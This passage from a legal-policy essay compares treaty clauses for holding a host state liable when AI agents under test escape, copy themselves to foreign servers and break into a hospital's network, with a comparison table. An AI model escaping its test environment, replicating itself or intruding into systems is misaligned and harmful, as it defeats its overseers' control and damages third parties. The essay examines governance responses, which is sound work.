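The presumption would have required State A to take the same care as under the due diligence clause and to keep records good enough to prove it. State A has an unread alert and no inspection report, so it would lose. The presumption about causation might matter even more. If an inspection had only about a 50% chance of protecting the hospital, neither government can prove what would have happened, and the one with the burden of proof loses. For the missed inspection alone, State B would recover nothing under the ordinary rule and the full $8 million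 under this clause. The treaty would have to state the presumption about causation clearly, because the seabed judges held that a causal link "cannot be presumed".

A presumption resembles the French obligation of result but is less strict, because State A only has to prove that it took reasonable care, while the carrier of the missing crate has to prove an outside cause. A careful state with poor records would still struggle to prove its care. State A might also have to choose between paying and revealing its developers' security arrangements to a rival, so the tribunal would need the power to hear evidence in private.

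The deadline clause would probably have helped the hospital most. State A received the alert fourteen days before the break-in, so it would have had to halt the test at least thirteen days before the break-in. This assumes the agents were still running on machines in State A. If they had already copied themselves to servers elsewhere, State A could not have halted those copies, but its warning would have given other governments a chance to do so.

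Its wording has to start the clock when State A *receives* the report, or an official could delay the start by not opening the message. It also has to make the escape the trigger, rather than the damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes an incident that would not have triggered the European reporting duty because there was no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to widen the definition through guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. In the Hugging Face affair, if the clock had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it would have started 23 days after the June alert and a week after the damage.

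A deadline is also useless if nobody tells the government about an escape, so State A would need a domestic law requiring developers to report escapes within hours. Each false alarm could stop a large test, so the treaty should let the test resume once an inspector has found the cause.

| Clause | When was State A in breach? | If State A had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents still got in |
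|---|---|---|
| Result | When the agents entered the hospital's network | Still in breach |
| Due diligence | When the agents entered, if State B can prove carelessness | Not in breach |
| Specified steps | When the test began without an inspection | Not in breach, if it took each step |
| Presumption | When the agents entered, unless State A can prove its care | Not in breach, if it can prove its care |
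| Deadline | One day after the alert arrived | Not in breach, if it halted the runs and notified the others in time |

For private systems that misbehave unprompted, the best treaty would combine the last four clauses. The specified steps and the deadline give officials clear instructions and give State B grounds to complain early. The presumption addresses the missing evidence, and the general duty of care covers dangers nobody thought to list. The result clause should apply to agents that a government runs itself.

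Under this combination, host states and their neighbors would probably disagree about whether proof that a state took every listed step should automatically defeat the presumption. State A would want it to, so that it could know in advance that it was safe from claims. State B would object that a government could then take every listed step and still ignore an obvious danger. On a similar question, the seabed judges took a middle position. They said that meeting the direct obligations was "a relevant factor" in deciding whether a state had been diligent, but was not enough to prove it. An AI treaty should probably do the same, even though it would make some host states less willing to sign.
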